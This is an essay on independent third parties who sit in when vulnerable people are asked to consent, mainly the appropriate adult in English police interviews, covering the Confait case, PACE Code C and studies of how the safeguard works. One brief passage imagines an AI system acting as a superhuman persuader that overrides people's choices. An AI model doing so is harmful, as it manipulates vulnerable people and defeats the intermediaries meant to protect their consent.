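# Independent third parties present when vulnerable people are asked to consent

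## The third parties who sit in when vulnerable people are asked to agree

Rules in several fields call for an independent third party, or intermediary, when a vulnerable person is asked to agree to something important. The intermediary sits in on the conversation or sees the person alone first, so that the person's agreement is meaningful. The asker may be a police officer with questions, a researcher recruiting for a trial, a hospital with a patient who needs a kidney, or a bank that wants a wife to guarantee her husband's business loan. The person asked may be fifteen, ill, frightened, or unwilling to let a relative down.

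The main English example is the appropriate adult, who must support a child or vulnerable adult when police detain or interview them. The role goes back to a killing in south-east London in 1972.

### The Confait case

In the early hours of 22 April 1972, firefighters at 27 Doggett Road, Catford, found the body of Maxwell Confait, a 26-year-old lodger, behind a locked bedroom door. He had died of asphyxia and had marks of strangling. After several more fires nearby, police picked up Colin Lattimore, aged 18, and then Ronald Leighton, 15, and Ahmet Salih, 14. Lattimore was, in the official language of the time, "mentally subnormal". According to *Interpreting and Reframing the Appropriate Adult Safeguard*, Dehaghani's legal study of the role, one of the younger two had educational difficulties and the other spoke English as a second language. Officers questioned all three without a parent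 present. All three confessed to starting the fire at the house, and Lattimore and Leighton also confessed to the killing.

That November a jury convicted Leighton of murder, Lattimore of manslaughter and all three of arson. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions as unsafe in October 1975. The Home Secretary and the Attorney General then appointed Sir Henry Fisher, a former High Court judge, to inquire into how the case had come to trial, according to the file description at the National Archives.

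Fisher's findings were more mixed than the usual account, in which an inquiry vindicates three innocent youths. According to the Home Secretary Merlyn Rees's summary in Hansard (1977), the parliamentary record, Fisher criticised the police for interviewing the youths without their parents and for specific breaches of the rules on questioning, but rejected the claim that officers had assaulted them. He also thought it more likely than not that all three had taken part in the arson, and that Leighton and Salih had been involved in the killing. Christopher Price, the local MP, told the Commons that Fisher had got the probabilities "wildly wrong", and the minister replied that in law a quashed conviction is equivalent to an acquittal (Hansard, 1978). In 1980, after a further police investigation, the Attorney General declared all three innocent.

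The argument for a third party does not depend on settling this. Fisher found that Lattimore had no part in the killing he had confessed to. So even on the account least favourable to the youths, a vulnerable suspect alone with police officers had admitted to a homicide he did not commit. Price understood Fisher to be blaming Lattimore's two companions more than the police for the false confession, and found the theory bizarre.

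### From the Judges' Rules to PACE

A rule about third parties already existed in 1972. The Judges' Rules, which dated from 1912, told police how to question suspects so that their answers would be admissible in court. The accompanying directions said that officers should, as far as practicable, interview children only with a parent, a guardian or some other adult from outside the police present. Officers ignored this, and the confessions went to the jury anyway. Price told the Commons that Fisher's most shattering finding was how few people understood the rules, including eminent barristers and judges. Price thought police would go on breaking the rules as long as judges had discretion to overlook breaches, so he wanted courts to exclude automatically any evidence obtained that way.

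Fisher thought one case was too narrow a basis for rewriting criminal procedure, and recommended a Royal Commission. The Home Office had his report privately from March 1977, and the Prime Minister announced the Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure that June, six months before the report was published. The Commission reported in 1981. Parliament passed the Police and Criminal Evidence Act (PACE) in 1984, and it took effect in 1986. Code C, the PACE code of practice on detaining and questioning suspects, introduced the appropriate adult.

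The law did not adopt the automatic rule Price wanted. Dehaghani explains that an officer who fails to call an appropriate adult faces no civil or criminal sanction, because the requirement is in a code and not in the Act. The only remedy within PACE is exclusion of evidence at trial, so a suspect whose case never reaches trial has none. A court must exclude a confession if the prosecution cannot show that it was free of oppression and of circumstances likely to make it unreliable, and a judge may exclude any evidence that would make the proceedings unfair, but the absence of an appropriate adult is not enough by itself. Dehaghani concludes that the role, as the law now frames it, mainly protects the integrity of the evidence, and protects the suspect only when that also serves the suspect's interests. That seems right as a reading of the remedies, though the duties listed in the Code have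 become more generous to suspects over time. Other changes may have worked against suspects. Hardcastle, Paul and Cape (2026) argue in *Keeping pace?* that legislation, changes in charging and the changing role of custody officers have weakened the suspect's position over the forty years since PACE came into force.

### Who gets an appropriate adult, and what the role allows

Anyone who appears to be under 18 gets an appropriate adult automatically. For adults the police apply a functional test, which came into force on 31 July 2018, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2018) reported at the time. Under the current text, *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* (2023), an adult is vulnerable if, because of a mental health condition or mental disorder, any of the following applies:

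- they may have difficulty understanding or communicating about what detention, an interview or their rights will mean for them;
- they do not appear to understand the significance of what they hear, of the questions or of their own replies;
- they appear particularly prone to confusion about their position, to giving unreliable or self-incriminating information without meaning to, to acting on other people's suggestions without realising it, or to agreeing readily without protest.

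On paper, the threshold for treating someone as vulnerable is low. An officer who has any reason to suspect vulnerability must treat the person as vulnerable unless clear evidence dispels the suspicion. Being affected by drink or drugs does not count as vulnerability on its own. The older definition for adults focused on whether a suspect could understand questions and give reliable answers. The 2018 version added their ability to understand and use their rights, and their tendency to go along with suggestions. That tendency matters a good deal for consent, because a person can understand a request and still be unable to refuse it.

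For a child, the first choice of appropriate adult is a parent, a guardian or a representative of the authority that has the child in care, then a social worker, and if neither is available, any other responsible adult. For a vulnerable adult, it is a relative, guardian or carer, then someone experienced with vulnerable people, then any other responsible adult. Police officers, police employees and police contractors cannot serve, nor can a solicitor who is at the station in that capacity. Under the Code's guidance, someone with training is preferable to a relative for a vulnerable adult, but officers should respect the person's wishes if they would rather have a relative.

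The appropriate adult has four duties: to support, advise and assist the suspect; to observe whether the police are acting fairly, and tell an officer of inspector rank or above if they are not; to help the suspect communicate while respecting their right to say nothing; and to help the suspect understand their rights and have them respected. At the interview, police must tell the appropriate adult that they are "not expected to act simply as an observer". In a written answer available on Parallel Parliament's *Arrests and Police Custody* (2025), Home Office minister Sarah Jones listed the other occasions that call for an appropriate adult: the explanation of rights, the taking of forensic samples, and searches that expose intimate parts of the body.

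The suspect is entitled to talk to the appropriate adult in private at any time. The appropriate adult is entitled to inspect the whole custody record, and to ask for a solicitor even if the suspect has said they do not want one. The police must act on that request as promptly as if the suspect had made it.

But *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* also sets limits on the role, two of which bear directly on consent. The appropriate adult can ask for a solicitor to come to the station, but nobody can force the suspect to meet the solicitor if the suspect is "adamant" about refusing. And legal privilege, the rule that keeps conversations between lawyer and client out of court, does not cover the appropriate adult, so a court could compel them to repeat what the suspect told them in private. For this reason the guidance says that a suspect should always have the chance to see a solicitor without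 the appropriate adult in the room. This is awkward because the appropriate adult may have to miss the legal advice they are supposed to help a confused suspect understand.

The appropriate adult also has no power to end an interview. The police can remove an appropriate adult whose conduct prevents proper questioning, but a senior officer must first hear the adult's side, and the police must normally find a replacement before continuing. Dehaghani worries that police could treat a reminder of the right to silence as obstruction, since the Code does not clearly distinguish the two. An appropriate adult who walked out would still, in principle, halt the questioning, because police may not interview a vulnerable suspect in the adult's absence except in urgent cases that a superintendent authorises. The Code does not list this among the role's functions, and a nervous parent is unlikely to think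 of it.

### Why a police interview is a request for consent

Police interviews, like surgery and clinical trials, involve consent. Officers can arrest a suspect without agreement and can question someone who has said they will not answer, but they cannot force anyone to answer. Every suspect hears a caution that begins "You do not have to say anything" and has a right to free legal advice. A suspect who talks without a lawyer gives up both protections, and the police would often like them to.

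The procedure around those choices resembles a consent procedure quite closely. Officers must not try to dissuade anyone from taking legal advice, or volunteer that the process would be over sooner without a solicitor. If a detainee asks for a lawyer and then changes their mind, an inspector has to ask why, the detainee has to confirm the decision in writing, and the inspector has to authorise the interview. For someone who is not under arrest, the rules explicitly refer to consent. The interviewer may ask for the suspect's "informed consent" to a voluntary interview only after explaining their rights, and a vulnerable suspect must give that consent in front of the appropriate adult. A child also needs the agreement of a parent or guardian.

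The parallel is limited because refusing to join a trial should not disadvantage a patient, whereas the same police caution also warns that silence may harm the suspect's defence in court. The suspect can choose freely only within those terms, which an appropriate adult cannot change.

### Valid consent and the other intermediaries

On the standard account in medical and research ethics, consent is valid when it is informed, capable and voluntary. It is informed if the person has received and understood what matters about the proposal, including the risks and the option of refusing. It is capable if the person can understand, retain and weigh that information and communicate a choice. It is voluntary if the person chooses without coercion, undue pressure or manipulation. A person is vulnerable to a request when something about them or their situation makes one of these conditions likely to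 fail. Code C's test for adults covers only causes within the person, so a healthy woman whose brother needs a kidney would not meet it, even though she may find it nearly impossible to refuse.

Different fields have created different intermediaries to address these failures. The table shows the usual pattern for each role, but institutions vary, especially in research and transplantation.

| Role | What triggers it | Private access | Expertise | Power to stop | Who appoints |
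|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate adult (police, England and Wales) | Suspect is under 18, or police have reason to suspect vulnerability | Yes, but without legal privilege | None required | None; can complain to an inspector or ask for a solicitor | Police secure attendance, starting with family or carers |
| Research subject advocate (US research institutions) | Institution's policy, often for riskier studies | Usually possible | Research ethics and rules, often nursing | Usually none; can go to the ethics board | The research institution |
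| Consent monitor (research) | Ethics board decides that a study needs one | Not usually; watches the conversation | Varies | Usually none; reports to the board, which can suspend a study | The ethics board, or the institution on its behalf |
| Impartial witness (clinical trials) | Person asked, or their representative, cannot read | Not part of the role | Ability to read the documents | Can refuse to sign | No fixed appointer; often the study team finds one |
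| Living donor advocate (US transplant hospitals) | Someone offers an organ while alive | Yes | Donation, transplantation and consent | Ranges from advice to a veto | The transplant hospital |
| Mental capacity advocate (England and Wales) | Person lacks capacity for certain serious decisions and has no suitable relative or friend to consult | Yes, and access to relevant records | Specialist training | None; can challenge the decision, in court if necessary | The health body or local authority making the decision |
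| Solicitor advising a guarantor (England and Wales) | Lender knows that someone is guaranteeing a spouse's or relative's debt | Yes, without the borrower | Law | No general veto; can withhold the confirmation the lender wants | The guarantor, usually at the lender's prompting |

The roles protect different conditions of valid consent. An impartial witness is there almost entirely to confirm that someone accurately explained the form to a person who could not read it. The witness also attests that consent appeared to be free, but has little means of checking. Consent monitors and research subject advocates attend to information and to pressure from the study team, and may also notice that a participant does not understand. Living donor advocates and guarantors' solicitors usually deal with capable adults. They check understanding, but the distinctive danger is that a family member's need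 puts pressure on the person to agree, so both see the person without that family member. The mental capacity advocate represents someone who cannot give valid consent, and conveys their known wishes to whoever must decide in their best interests. The appropriate adult has to attend to information, pressure and capacity at once, often with no training.

The last column also shows that whoever is asking for consent, or an institution close to them, chooses or summons the intermediary in most of these roles. Nearly all the intermediaries have the right to object but cannot stop the process.

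People disagree about what an intermediary changes. Some think the intermediary helps largely by being present, because officers and researchers behave better in front of an outsider and the person asked has somebody to turn to. Critics reply that a silent third party can leave people worse off, because a court or an ethics board will later treat the intermediary's attendance as a sign that the consent was sound. Others think presence matters much less than a private conversation with the person and the authority to stop the session. The dispute changes if the asker is a superhuman persuader, an AI system that changes people's minds or choices more than the best human persuaders do. Pessimists expect such a system to out-argue both the intermediary and the person asked. Defenders of the human role answer that an intermediary who can delay or end the session does not have to win the argument.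 Others propose giving the job to other software, which would watch the persuader or answer it on the person's behalf.

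## The case that an independent person's presence protects the person being asked

An intermediary may protect a vulnerable person through a presence effect, meaning a change in other people's behaviour because an intermediary is in the room, whether or not the intermediary speaks. Medford, Gudjonsson and Pearse (2003), in *The Efficacy of the Appropriate Adult Safeguard During Police Interviewing*, found that appropriate adults contributed little by what they said and did, but that their presence seemed to have a "decisive effect" on how police officers and lawyers behaved. If they are right, most of the protection comes from the presence effect, and a police force could do a lot of good simply by making sure that someone always attends, even if the only person available is an untrained volunteer or a worried parent.

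English judges have given somewhat similar reasons for having an appropriate adult, in the few relevant judgments that Dehaghani discusses. In *Weekes*, the court thought fairness required someone older to be there to help a young suspect answer or to advise him. In a 2013 case about 17-year-olds, the High Court spoke of helping a young person faced with an intimidating system. The Court of Appeal has described the appropriate adult as someone who makes unreliable answers less likely by seeing that the interview is fair and helping the police and the suspect understand each other. These judges assumed that an appropriate adult would act when necessary, so their reasoning supports the case for presence only if those who attend do act, or if attendance alone has an effect.

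### Four ways presence could protect someone

Most obviously, officers may behave better when someone is watching. An officer who wants to mislead a suspect, or to repeat a question until the answer changes, has to do it in front of a person who can complain to an inspector that evening and later describe it to a court. A recording also discourages this, but someone has to play it, usually months afterwards and only if the case is contested. The appropriate adult can react immediately, and is also present for parts of custody that the interview tape does not cover, such as the explanation of rights.

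This works only if officers think the appropriate adult might object, and some of them probably do not. An officer who sees the adult as a calming influence has little reason to feel watched. Jessiman and Cameron (2017), in *The role of the appropriate adult in supporting vulnerable adults in custody*, interviewed 25 professionals connected with four English appropriate adult services, including nine appropriate adults and four police staff. Most acknowledged that emotional support for suspects also helped the police, because a calm suspect allows the investigation to proceed. Several thought a key part of the role was making sure the police could carry out their investigation, and one appropriate adult spoke of helping them "get the results they need". *Police Officers' Perceptions of the Appropriate Adult Role* (2025) reported that officers regard the role as supportive but are still confused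 about it.

An independent person's presence could also make the suspect less isolated. Someone alone with police officers has nobody to ask what a question meant, and may decide that agreeing is the quickest way home. A companion gives them somebody to look at and a reason to think that their own account might count. This should matter most to people who readily agree with whatever others suggest, a group that Code C specifically counts as vulnerable. But the effect depends on who the companion is. Some people with experience of custody told Jessiman and Cameron they worried that a parent would be angry or disappointed on hearing the interview, and a suspect with that worry has to placate the parent as well as the police.

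An appropriate adult can also ask for a solicitor even when the suspect has declined one, and most of those in Jessiman and Cameron's study said they would encourage the suspect to have one. This is the most concrete of the mechanisms, because a solicitor can give confidential advice, including advice to say nothing. A third party may also make a solicitor who is already there work harder. Dehaghani points out that solicitors, like appropriate adults, rely on a good working relationship with the police. A solicitor who is reluctant to irritate officers over a confused client may find it easier to interrupt if someone else in the room has noticed the confusion too.

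Finally, a court deciding whether the interview was fair can hear from a witness who was there and does not work for the police. In R v Utip (2003), summarised by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, the defendant argued that acute mental illness had probably distorted his answers. The trial judge heard from the appropriate adult and a psychiatrist, considered the interview, and allowed the jury to hear it. So a witness may make the court's decision more accurate without helping the suspect. Because legal privilege does not cover the appropriate adult, their evidence could even help the prosecution.

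### The London interviews of February 1997

Medford and colleagues examined whether any of this happens. They reviewed the records of suspects held at 74 Metropolitan Police charging stations in February 1997 and analysed audio tapes of 501 interviews, 365 with vulnerable adults and 136 with juveniles, then defined as suspects under 17. They also compared interviews with and without an appropriate adult.

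For each interview, the researchers noted its length, the number of officers, who the appropriate adult was, and whether the suspect had a legal representative. They also classified the appropriate adults' interventions as appropriate or inappropriate. Under the duties in Code C, it would be appropriate to ask an officer to simplify a question, but not to answer for the suspect. Appropriate interventions outnumbered inappropriate ones by more than four to one.

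That ratio shows that appropriate adults seldom did the wrong thing when they spoke, which is reassuring, but it does not show that they protected people much. They contributed most often to the legal and procedural formalities of the interview, and these contributions count as appropriate interventions just as objections to unfair questions do. The ratio also leaves out occasions when an appropriate adult should have spoken but stayed silent, which critics of the role regard as the bigger problem.

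The case for presence therefore rests on the comparison between interviews. Medford and colleagues found three differences when an appropriate adult was there:

- vulnerable adults were more likely to have a legal representative;
- officers put less interrogative pressure on the suspect, which roughly means that they pushed less hard for admissions or changed answers;
- the legal representatives took a more active part.

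All the interviews in the comparison were taped, and the officers knew it. So if the appropriate adult's presence caused the differences, its effect was in addition to any effect of recording on police behaviour. Defenders of the role could make more of this. But the tapes don't show what officers said in the corridor or the cell, and an officer who holds back in front of an appropriate adult might apply the pressure there instead.

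### Other explanations for the same differences

Custody officers decided which suspects to call an appropriate adult for, and their reasons could have produced some or all of the pattern even if the appropriate adults had no effect.

Conscientious officers may be one reason that an appropriate adult's presence appears to affect legal representation and pressure more than it does. An officer who follows the Code on appropriate adults probably also explains the right to a lawyer properly, and may work with colleagues who question people fairly.

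How obvious the suspect's difficulties were may also skew the comparison. Dehaghani reports earlier research in which custody officers often reserved appropriate adults for adult suspects who seemed "childlike". Officers may go easier on a man who plainly cannot follow the question, and his solicitor has more reason to interrupt. Both tendencies would make the appropriate adult's presence seem more protective than it is. But such a man may also give muddled answers that officers press him to clarify, which would hide some of any real effect.

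Dehaghani also reports that when officers decide whether to call an appropriate adult, they mainly consider whether someone might later challenge the evidence. This suggests appropriate adults were present disproportionately in serious or contested cases. Suspects in serious cases are more likely to want a lawyer, and the lawyer has more to do, so two of the three differences would appear even if the appropriate adult had no effect. The third, pressure, could be biased in either direction, because officers have more to gain from an admission in a serious case but also expect a defence barrister to go through the transcript.

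A solicitor who finds a confused client at the station may insist that the police call an appropriate adult. A solicitor who does this is presumably also likely to speak up in the interview, so in such cases the solicitor might account for all three differences, including the gentler questioning.

The most troubling possibility is that officers put little pressure on suspects with appropriate adults because those suspects were the most compliant. Officers mostly press people who resist, so a low level of pressure would then reflect how easily the suspects gave in. The measure cannot distinguish a suspect protected by the adult's presence from one who agreed straight away.

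Gudjonsson (2000) surveyed psychiatrists, police doctors, lawyers and police officers about fitness for interview. All four groups tended to treat an appropriate adult and a solicitor as interchangeable, and rarely thought a suspect needed both. If custody officers in 1997 thought the same way, suspects with an appropriate adult should have been less likely to have a lawyer. Medford and colleagues found they were more likely to have one, so an appropriate adult's real effect on legal representation could be larger than the comparison suggests.

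The finding about lawyers seems the most credible of the three, though not decisive, because the Code gives appropriate adults a direct way to bring it about and at least one likely bias works against it. The finding about pressure is less secure. It depends on judgements of tone and tactics by people who could usually hear whether an appropriate adult was there, and compliant suspects or careful officers could easily explain it.

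The juvenile cases provide little evidence about causation, because the rules required an appropriate adult for every juvenile and any who went without were probably unusual. Researchers cannot run the simplest randomised trial, since deliberately withholding appropriate adults from vulnerable suspects would breach the Code. They could get closer to an answer by studying places or times where the supply of appropriate adults changed for reasons unrelated to the suspects, such as when a force gains a volunteer scheme or a scheme closes at night, and checking whether legal advice and police questioning changed too. The 1997 tapes also predate the current definition of vulnerability by more than twenty years, so a new comparison would be worthwhile even if the old one had no flaws.

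### What happens in court when nobody was there

Presence has another source of force, which is what an absence may cost the prosecution. Three sections of PACE are relevant.

Under section 76 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, if the defence claims that a confession was obtained by oppression or in circumstances likely to make it unreliable, the judge must exclude it, even if it may be true, unless the prosecution disproves the claim beyond reasonable doubt. The exclusion is limited, because the prosecution can still use facts that officers discovered as a result of the confession. If an inadmissible confession leads officers to a knife, the jury can still hear about the knife.

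Section 78 of the 1984 Act gives the judge discretion to exclude unfair prosecution evidence of any kind. The judge considers all the circumstances, including how the police obtained the evidence.

Section 77 is narrower. It applies where the case depends wholly or substantially on a confession, the defendant is "mentally handicapped" (still the Act's term), and no independent person was there when he confessed. The judge must then warn the jury of a special need for caution before convicting on the confession, and explain why. The definition requires arrested or incomplete development of mind with significant impairment of intelligence and social functioning, so it would not ordinarily cover someone with a mental illness such as schizophrenia. For the people it does cover, an independent person's presence at the confession removes the judge's duty to give this warning, however little that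 person did.

The Court of Appeal's January 1999 decision in R v Aspinall shows how exclusion can work. According to Mental Health Law Online's summary, *R v Aspinall (Paul James)*, police arrested Aspinall near a cache of drugs. A doctor examined him, confirmed that he had schizophrenia, and considered him fit for interview. The officer who allowed the interview did not know about the illness. Aspinall had by then been in custody for some time, and he answered questions without an appropriate adult or legal advice.

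At trial, a psychiatrist said that the illness might have made Aspinall less able to cope with questions, and that he might have given whatever answers he thought would get him released. The judge admitted the interview anyway, reasoning that Aspinall had seemed able to deal with it and so had not needed an appropriate adult.

The Court of Appeal overturned Aspinall's conviction. It held that the judge had given too much weight to how lucid he seemed and had not considered the safeguard's purpose, including the appropriate adult's role in considering whether to get legal advice. Aspinall clearly should have had an appropriate adult, so admitting the interview was unfair, particularly as he had no lawyer either. LCCSA's *R v Paul James Aspinall* (1999) describes the breach as fundamental to the fairness of the evidence.

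This reasoning fits the case for having an independent person present well. Someone can understand every question and still say whatever he thinks will let him leave, and a transcript of sensible answers will not show this. The court also saw the absence of an appropriate adult as partly a lost chance to get a solicitor, and access to a solicitor is the protective mechanism best supported by the 1997 interviews.

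In LCCSA's *R v W (2010)*, the Court of Appeal also treated a vulnerable person's confession as unreliable under section 76, because there was a realistic likelihood that the person would have made no admissions with an appropriate adult present. This test requires a court to estimate the effect of an adult's presence in a single case, which is harder than anything Medford and colleagues attempted. In LCCSA's *R v J (2003)*, the Court of Appeal found a 1989 manslaughter conviction unsafe. It was highly likely that the police had known of the defendant's mental impairment, and he should have had an appropriate adult.

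But courts do not automatically exclude an interview held without an appropriate adult. In *Lee Metcalf v R* (2026), police had interviewed a man about an alleged rape with a solicitor but no appropriate adult present. The custody log described him as a paranoid schizophrenic but recorded no risks. After hearing from his psychiatrist and watching the video, the Court of Appeal accepted that he had been vulnerable, in ways too subtle for a lay person to notice, and that a vulnerable person should have an appropriate adult at interview. It still held that the trial court had properly admitted the interview. The solicitor had advised the man beforehand, told him to wait for questions and brought him back to the point when he wandered, and the man had made no admissions. The court relied on *R v Lewis* (reported in 1996), where the functions of a solicitor and an appropriate adult were thought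 to be "very largely the same".

Aspinall and Metcalf are compatible, since only one of the two men had a lawyer. Together they suggest that the courts care less about whether an appropriate adult was absent than about whether somebody competent was protecting the suspect. That is sensible, but it gives police less reason to call an appropriate adult when a solicitor is coming, and so reinforces the habit that Gudjonsson found. Dehaghani is more critical of the courts generally. She argues that they have read the exclusion rules restrictively, sometimes sympathised with officers who could not remember every item of the Code, and treated the availability of a section 77 warning as a reason not to exclude a confession. An officer deciding at midnight whether to wait two hours for an appropriate adult therefore risks losing evidence only if the case gets to trial, and even then the court may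 admit it.

### What people who had been in custody wanted

Jessiman and Cameron also held two focus groups in 2016 with 13 people who would have qualified for an appropriate adult, eight with learning disabilities and five with mental health difficulties. All had been through at least one police interview in custody, but only six had ever had an appropriate adult present. The other seven discussed what they would have wanted.

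The participants remembered custody as confusing and frightening. Above all, they wanted somebody to explain why they were there, how long it would last, what the questions meant and what rights they had. Most thought they could then have managed better on their own. Next, they wanted emotional support from someone "on my side", and one participant with a learning disability wanted protection from being laughed at. When one man said he had refused an appropriate adult because the idea was patronising, others in his group disagreed and said it was a necessary safeguard against the police putting words in your mouth. Several participants said they needed support more because they were a woman among men, or a black man in police custody, than because of any mental vulnerability, and Code C's test for adults would not pick up either of these reasons.

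This is good evidence that isolation is part of the experience, but weaker evidence that an appropriate adult relieves it. The groups were small, and people may have held back in front of each other. Those who had an appropriate adult gave mixed accounts. For four of them, that adult was a parent. Two were glad to have a family member who knew them well, but one man said his mother was uncomfortable and had no idea how to help, and that he felt bad for putting her through it.

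The participants wanted an appropriate adult who was calm, listened, communicated well and knew the procedures, not someone who simply attended. The professionals cared most about how quickly an appropriate adult arrived, which was the main and often the only thing that services measured, but no participant in either focus group mentioned it. Some participants had felt worse off with an unsupportive professional beside them. One participant with mental health difficulties described being ignored by police, who would listen to someone with a title saying the same thing, even when that person was misrepresenting what the participant meant.

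## The case that a silent third party makes bad consent look valid

Critics of the appropriate adult safeguard argue that the adult seldom acts when the suspect needs help, and that anyone who later reads the record sees that an adult was present and trusts the suspect's answers more than they should. If both claims are right, a vulnerable suspect can be worse off with a silent appropriate adult than with none, because a defence lawyer can at least object if the adult was absent.

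This case needs separate evidence that courts give weight to a silent intermediary's attendance and that attendance does not restrain the police. A silent intermediary does no harm in court if judges and juries ignore attendance, and a court is not mistaken to give attendance weight if it does restrain the police, as the London interviews of 1997 suggest it may.

### How often appropriate adults miss the moment to act

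The complaint about passivity goes back at least to Evans's *Police interviews with juveniles* (1993), a study for the Royal Commission on Criminal Justice. *The 'appropriate adult'* (Farrugia and Gabbert, 2019) reports that Evans found appropriate adults passive and that Pierpoint reached a similar conclusion about volunteers in 2001. American parents seem to behave similarly. Hayley Cleary, who studies how police question children, analysed video recordings of juvenile interrogations, nearly all about serious or violent crimes. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that most of the parents who attended said nothing for most of the interview, and that parents defended their child in five cases.

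Silence is ambiguous, though, since an appropriate adult may have had no reason to speak. Farrugia and Gabbert therefore also counted missed interventions, when official guidance called for the adult to act and the adult did not. They asked five police forces for interviews in which a suspect with a mental disorder had an appropriate adult present, and used 27 conducted between 2002 and 2015. Twenty were about murder or attempted murder and seven about sexual offences. Twelve suspects made a full admission, three made a partial admission, and twelve denied the offence. A lawyer was present in 23 of the interviews.

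The researchers used transcripts to compare what the appropriate adult said, or failed to say, with the guidance in Code C. On average, an adult made 1.04 appropriate interventions per interview and 0.33 inappropriate ones, and missed 7.48. The adults therefore intervened on about one in eight of the occasions when the guidance called for it. The number of appropriate interventions varied so widely that a few adults probably made much of the total, while many made none. The table shows the most common missed interventions and the less common failure to check that the suspect understood the caution.

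| What happened without the appropriate adult stepping in | Average per interview |
|---|---|
| An officer challenged the suspect improperly | 1.41 |
| The suspect misunderstood a question or needed it clarified | 1.19 |
| The suspect seemed distressed or unwell and nobody acknowledged it | 1.11 |
| The suspect guessed at answers | 0.74 |
| The interview ran long, or the suspect did not get a break | 0.67 |
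| Nobody checked that the suspect understood their legal rights | 0.63 |
| An officer led the suspect or suggested answers | 0.59 |
| Nobody checked that the suspect understood the caution | 0.26 |

Several of these directly affect consent. Suspects who have not understood the caution cannot make an informed decision about whether to answer, and suspects who guess at answers may incriminate themselves by giving details they do not know.

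When the adults did intervene appropriately, their interventions were mostly mild. They told officers that a suspect was upset or had misunderstood, read out and signed statements, helped with CCTV footage, and confirmed that a suspect was still awake. Farrugia and Gabbert list no appropriate interventions that objected to an officer's pressure or leading questions, although officers used both repeatedly. The researchers conclude that the adults "appeared to know what to do but not when to do it". That seems generous, because adults who never objected to the most common problem may not have known that they were allowed to.

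The sample is small, and Farrugia and Gabbert could not tell which adults were trained and which were relatives. But the same problem appears in later interviews, including some with an interview manager, a specialist police may use in major investigations to advise the team on how to handle the suspect. Researchers examined 50 high-stakes interviews that specialist officers in three forces conducted between January 2016 and December 2019, half of them with an interview manager. The suspects included juveniles and adults with mental health conditions, learning disabilities or physical disabilities.

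In all 50 interviews, the appropriate adult should have spoken up at some point, most often about the suspect's welfare. The adults typically did nothing, and when they did intervene, they did so inadequately. They missed more opportunities in interviews with an interview manager than in those without, though this may only be because managers work on longer or harder cases. In the 25 interviews with a manager, the manager never made a necessary intervention that the adult had missed. A separate survey of 53 interview managers found a poor understanding of vulnerability and of the appropriate adult's role, which may help explain why managers didn't step in.

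### Whether the silence was a failure

Defenders of the role can reply that adults often stay silent because nothing needs saying. An adult who interrupts a fair interview wastes time and may unsettle a suspect who is coping. This is a good reply to arguments based only on how seldom adults speak, as in Cleary's finding about American parents, but not to counts of missed interventions, which include only moments when the researchers thought the adult should have spoken.

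The defenders might then say that the researchers judged with hindsight. The appropriate adult has a second or two to decide whether to intervene and may not know that the suspect has schizophrenia, whereas a researcher with a transcript and a checklist can stop at every question and already knows the diagnosis. A transcript also leaves out a reassuring nod, or a private conversation beforehand in which the adult explained the caution. Whether an officer's challenge was improper is a matter of judgement, and improper challenges, misunderstandings and unacknowledged distress make up about half of the missed interventions. A second coder, a serving police officer, went through roughly a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 95 per cent of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, because an officer might have been expected to judge colleagues leniently, but both coders used the same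 checklist and had the same benefit of hindsight.

An adult in the room can spot some of the failures without hindsight, such as an officer not checking that the suspect understands their rights, not checking that they understand the caution, or not explaining what the appropriate adult is for. The adults let these three omissions pass almost once per interview in total, nearly as often as they made appropriate interventions of any kind. So the objection about hindsight is a good reason to doubt the figure of 7.48, but it does not show that the adults were doing their job.

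A different reply is that the presence effect does not depend on speech. In *Of Rights and Roles*, which discusses young suspects in Northern Ireland, Quinn and Jackson (2007) argue that the appropriate adult's key role is to be a comforting presence who guides the young person through the procedures. On this view, a quiet adult may be doing most of what is needed.

Farrugia and Gabbert's results cannot refute the claim that an appropriate adult's presence restrains officers, because every interview they analysed had one and there was no comparison group. Officers might have challenged suspects improperly more often without one. But they still did so an average of 1.41 times per interview with an appropriate adult and usually a lawyer in the room, so any restraining effect was far from complete. Restraining officers also does little for a suspect who misunderstands a polite question.

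A comforting adult may even make a suspect readier to talk to the police. Kemp and Hodgson explain in *England and Wales* that the interviewing model English and Welsh police adopted in the early 1990s assumes that a relaxed suspect who has a rapport with the officer is more likely to cooperate. That is fine if the suspect has understood that talking is optional, but somebody has to check, and the adults in Farrugia and Gabbert's sample often did not.

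### Why appropriate adults stay silent

One reason is that the role is unclear. In *Can – and should – lawyers be considered 'appropriate' appropriate adults?*, Dehaghani and Newman (2019) point out that an adult could take "facilitating communication" to mean helping the police, and that fairness is difficult to define. An adult who is independent of the police is not necessarily on the suspect's side. Dehaghani argues that the safeguard has no conceptual framework, so people interpret it in several ways, which makes it less effective. In *Reconstructing the role of the appropriate adult in England and Wales*, Pierpoint (2006) found that volunteers had combined elements of legal fairness, welfare and crime prevention. A volunteer who thinks the job includes preventing crime has little reason to interrupt an interview that is producing a confession.

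In a focus group in the Midlands, Kemp and Hodgson found that appropriate adults had a policy of recommending a lawyer when a juvenile in custody was asked about having one. Most of them did not apply the policy to voluntary interviews, because they mistakenly thought that these did not deal formally with a crime. The prosecution can use answers from a voluntary interview in court just as it can use answers given in custody. The adults therefore did not make one of their most useful interventions in interviews that are supposed to depend on the suspect's consent. A manager from a youth offending team, which supervises young offenders, thought that police sometimes used voluntary interviews as a "fishing expedition" when they had no evidence.

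Deference to the police is another reason third parties stay silent. *The Appropriate Adult* (2023), which reports interviews with 14 people who had served as appropriate adults, found that they might be less likely to carry out their duties if other people working in custody created too much conflict. Dehaghani and Newman add that social workers may want to avoid conflict with the police. A social worker may need the same officers' cooperation on the next case.

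Relatives have no working relationship to protect, but police pressure on the suspect can affect them too, even when their interests don't conflict with the suspect's. In an article submitted to Vermont's legislature, Cleary (2023) describes a father who watched detectives swear at his 16-year-old son and call him a liar. The police said the boy could go home if he told the truth and would otherwise go to jail. The father told his son to say what they wanted to hear, and later testified that he had believed the promise. Cleary also cites a survey of 515 American parents, only 62 per cent of whom knew that US police may lawfully deceive a suspect during an interrogation. A parent who does not know this may accept false claims about the evidence as readily as the child does.

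Appropriate adults also tend to know little about the case. Most of those in Kemp and Hodgson's focus group said they first saw the juvenile just before the interview. Lawyers may keep them out of the privileged consultation in which suspect and lawyer discuss what to say. An adult who hears a muddled answer may therefore not know whether the suspect is confused or trying to follow legal advice. Asking for clarification could prompt a damaging answer. An adult who is unsure what counts as obstructing the interview will probably say too little.

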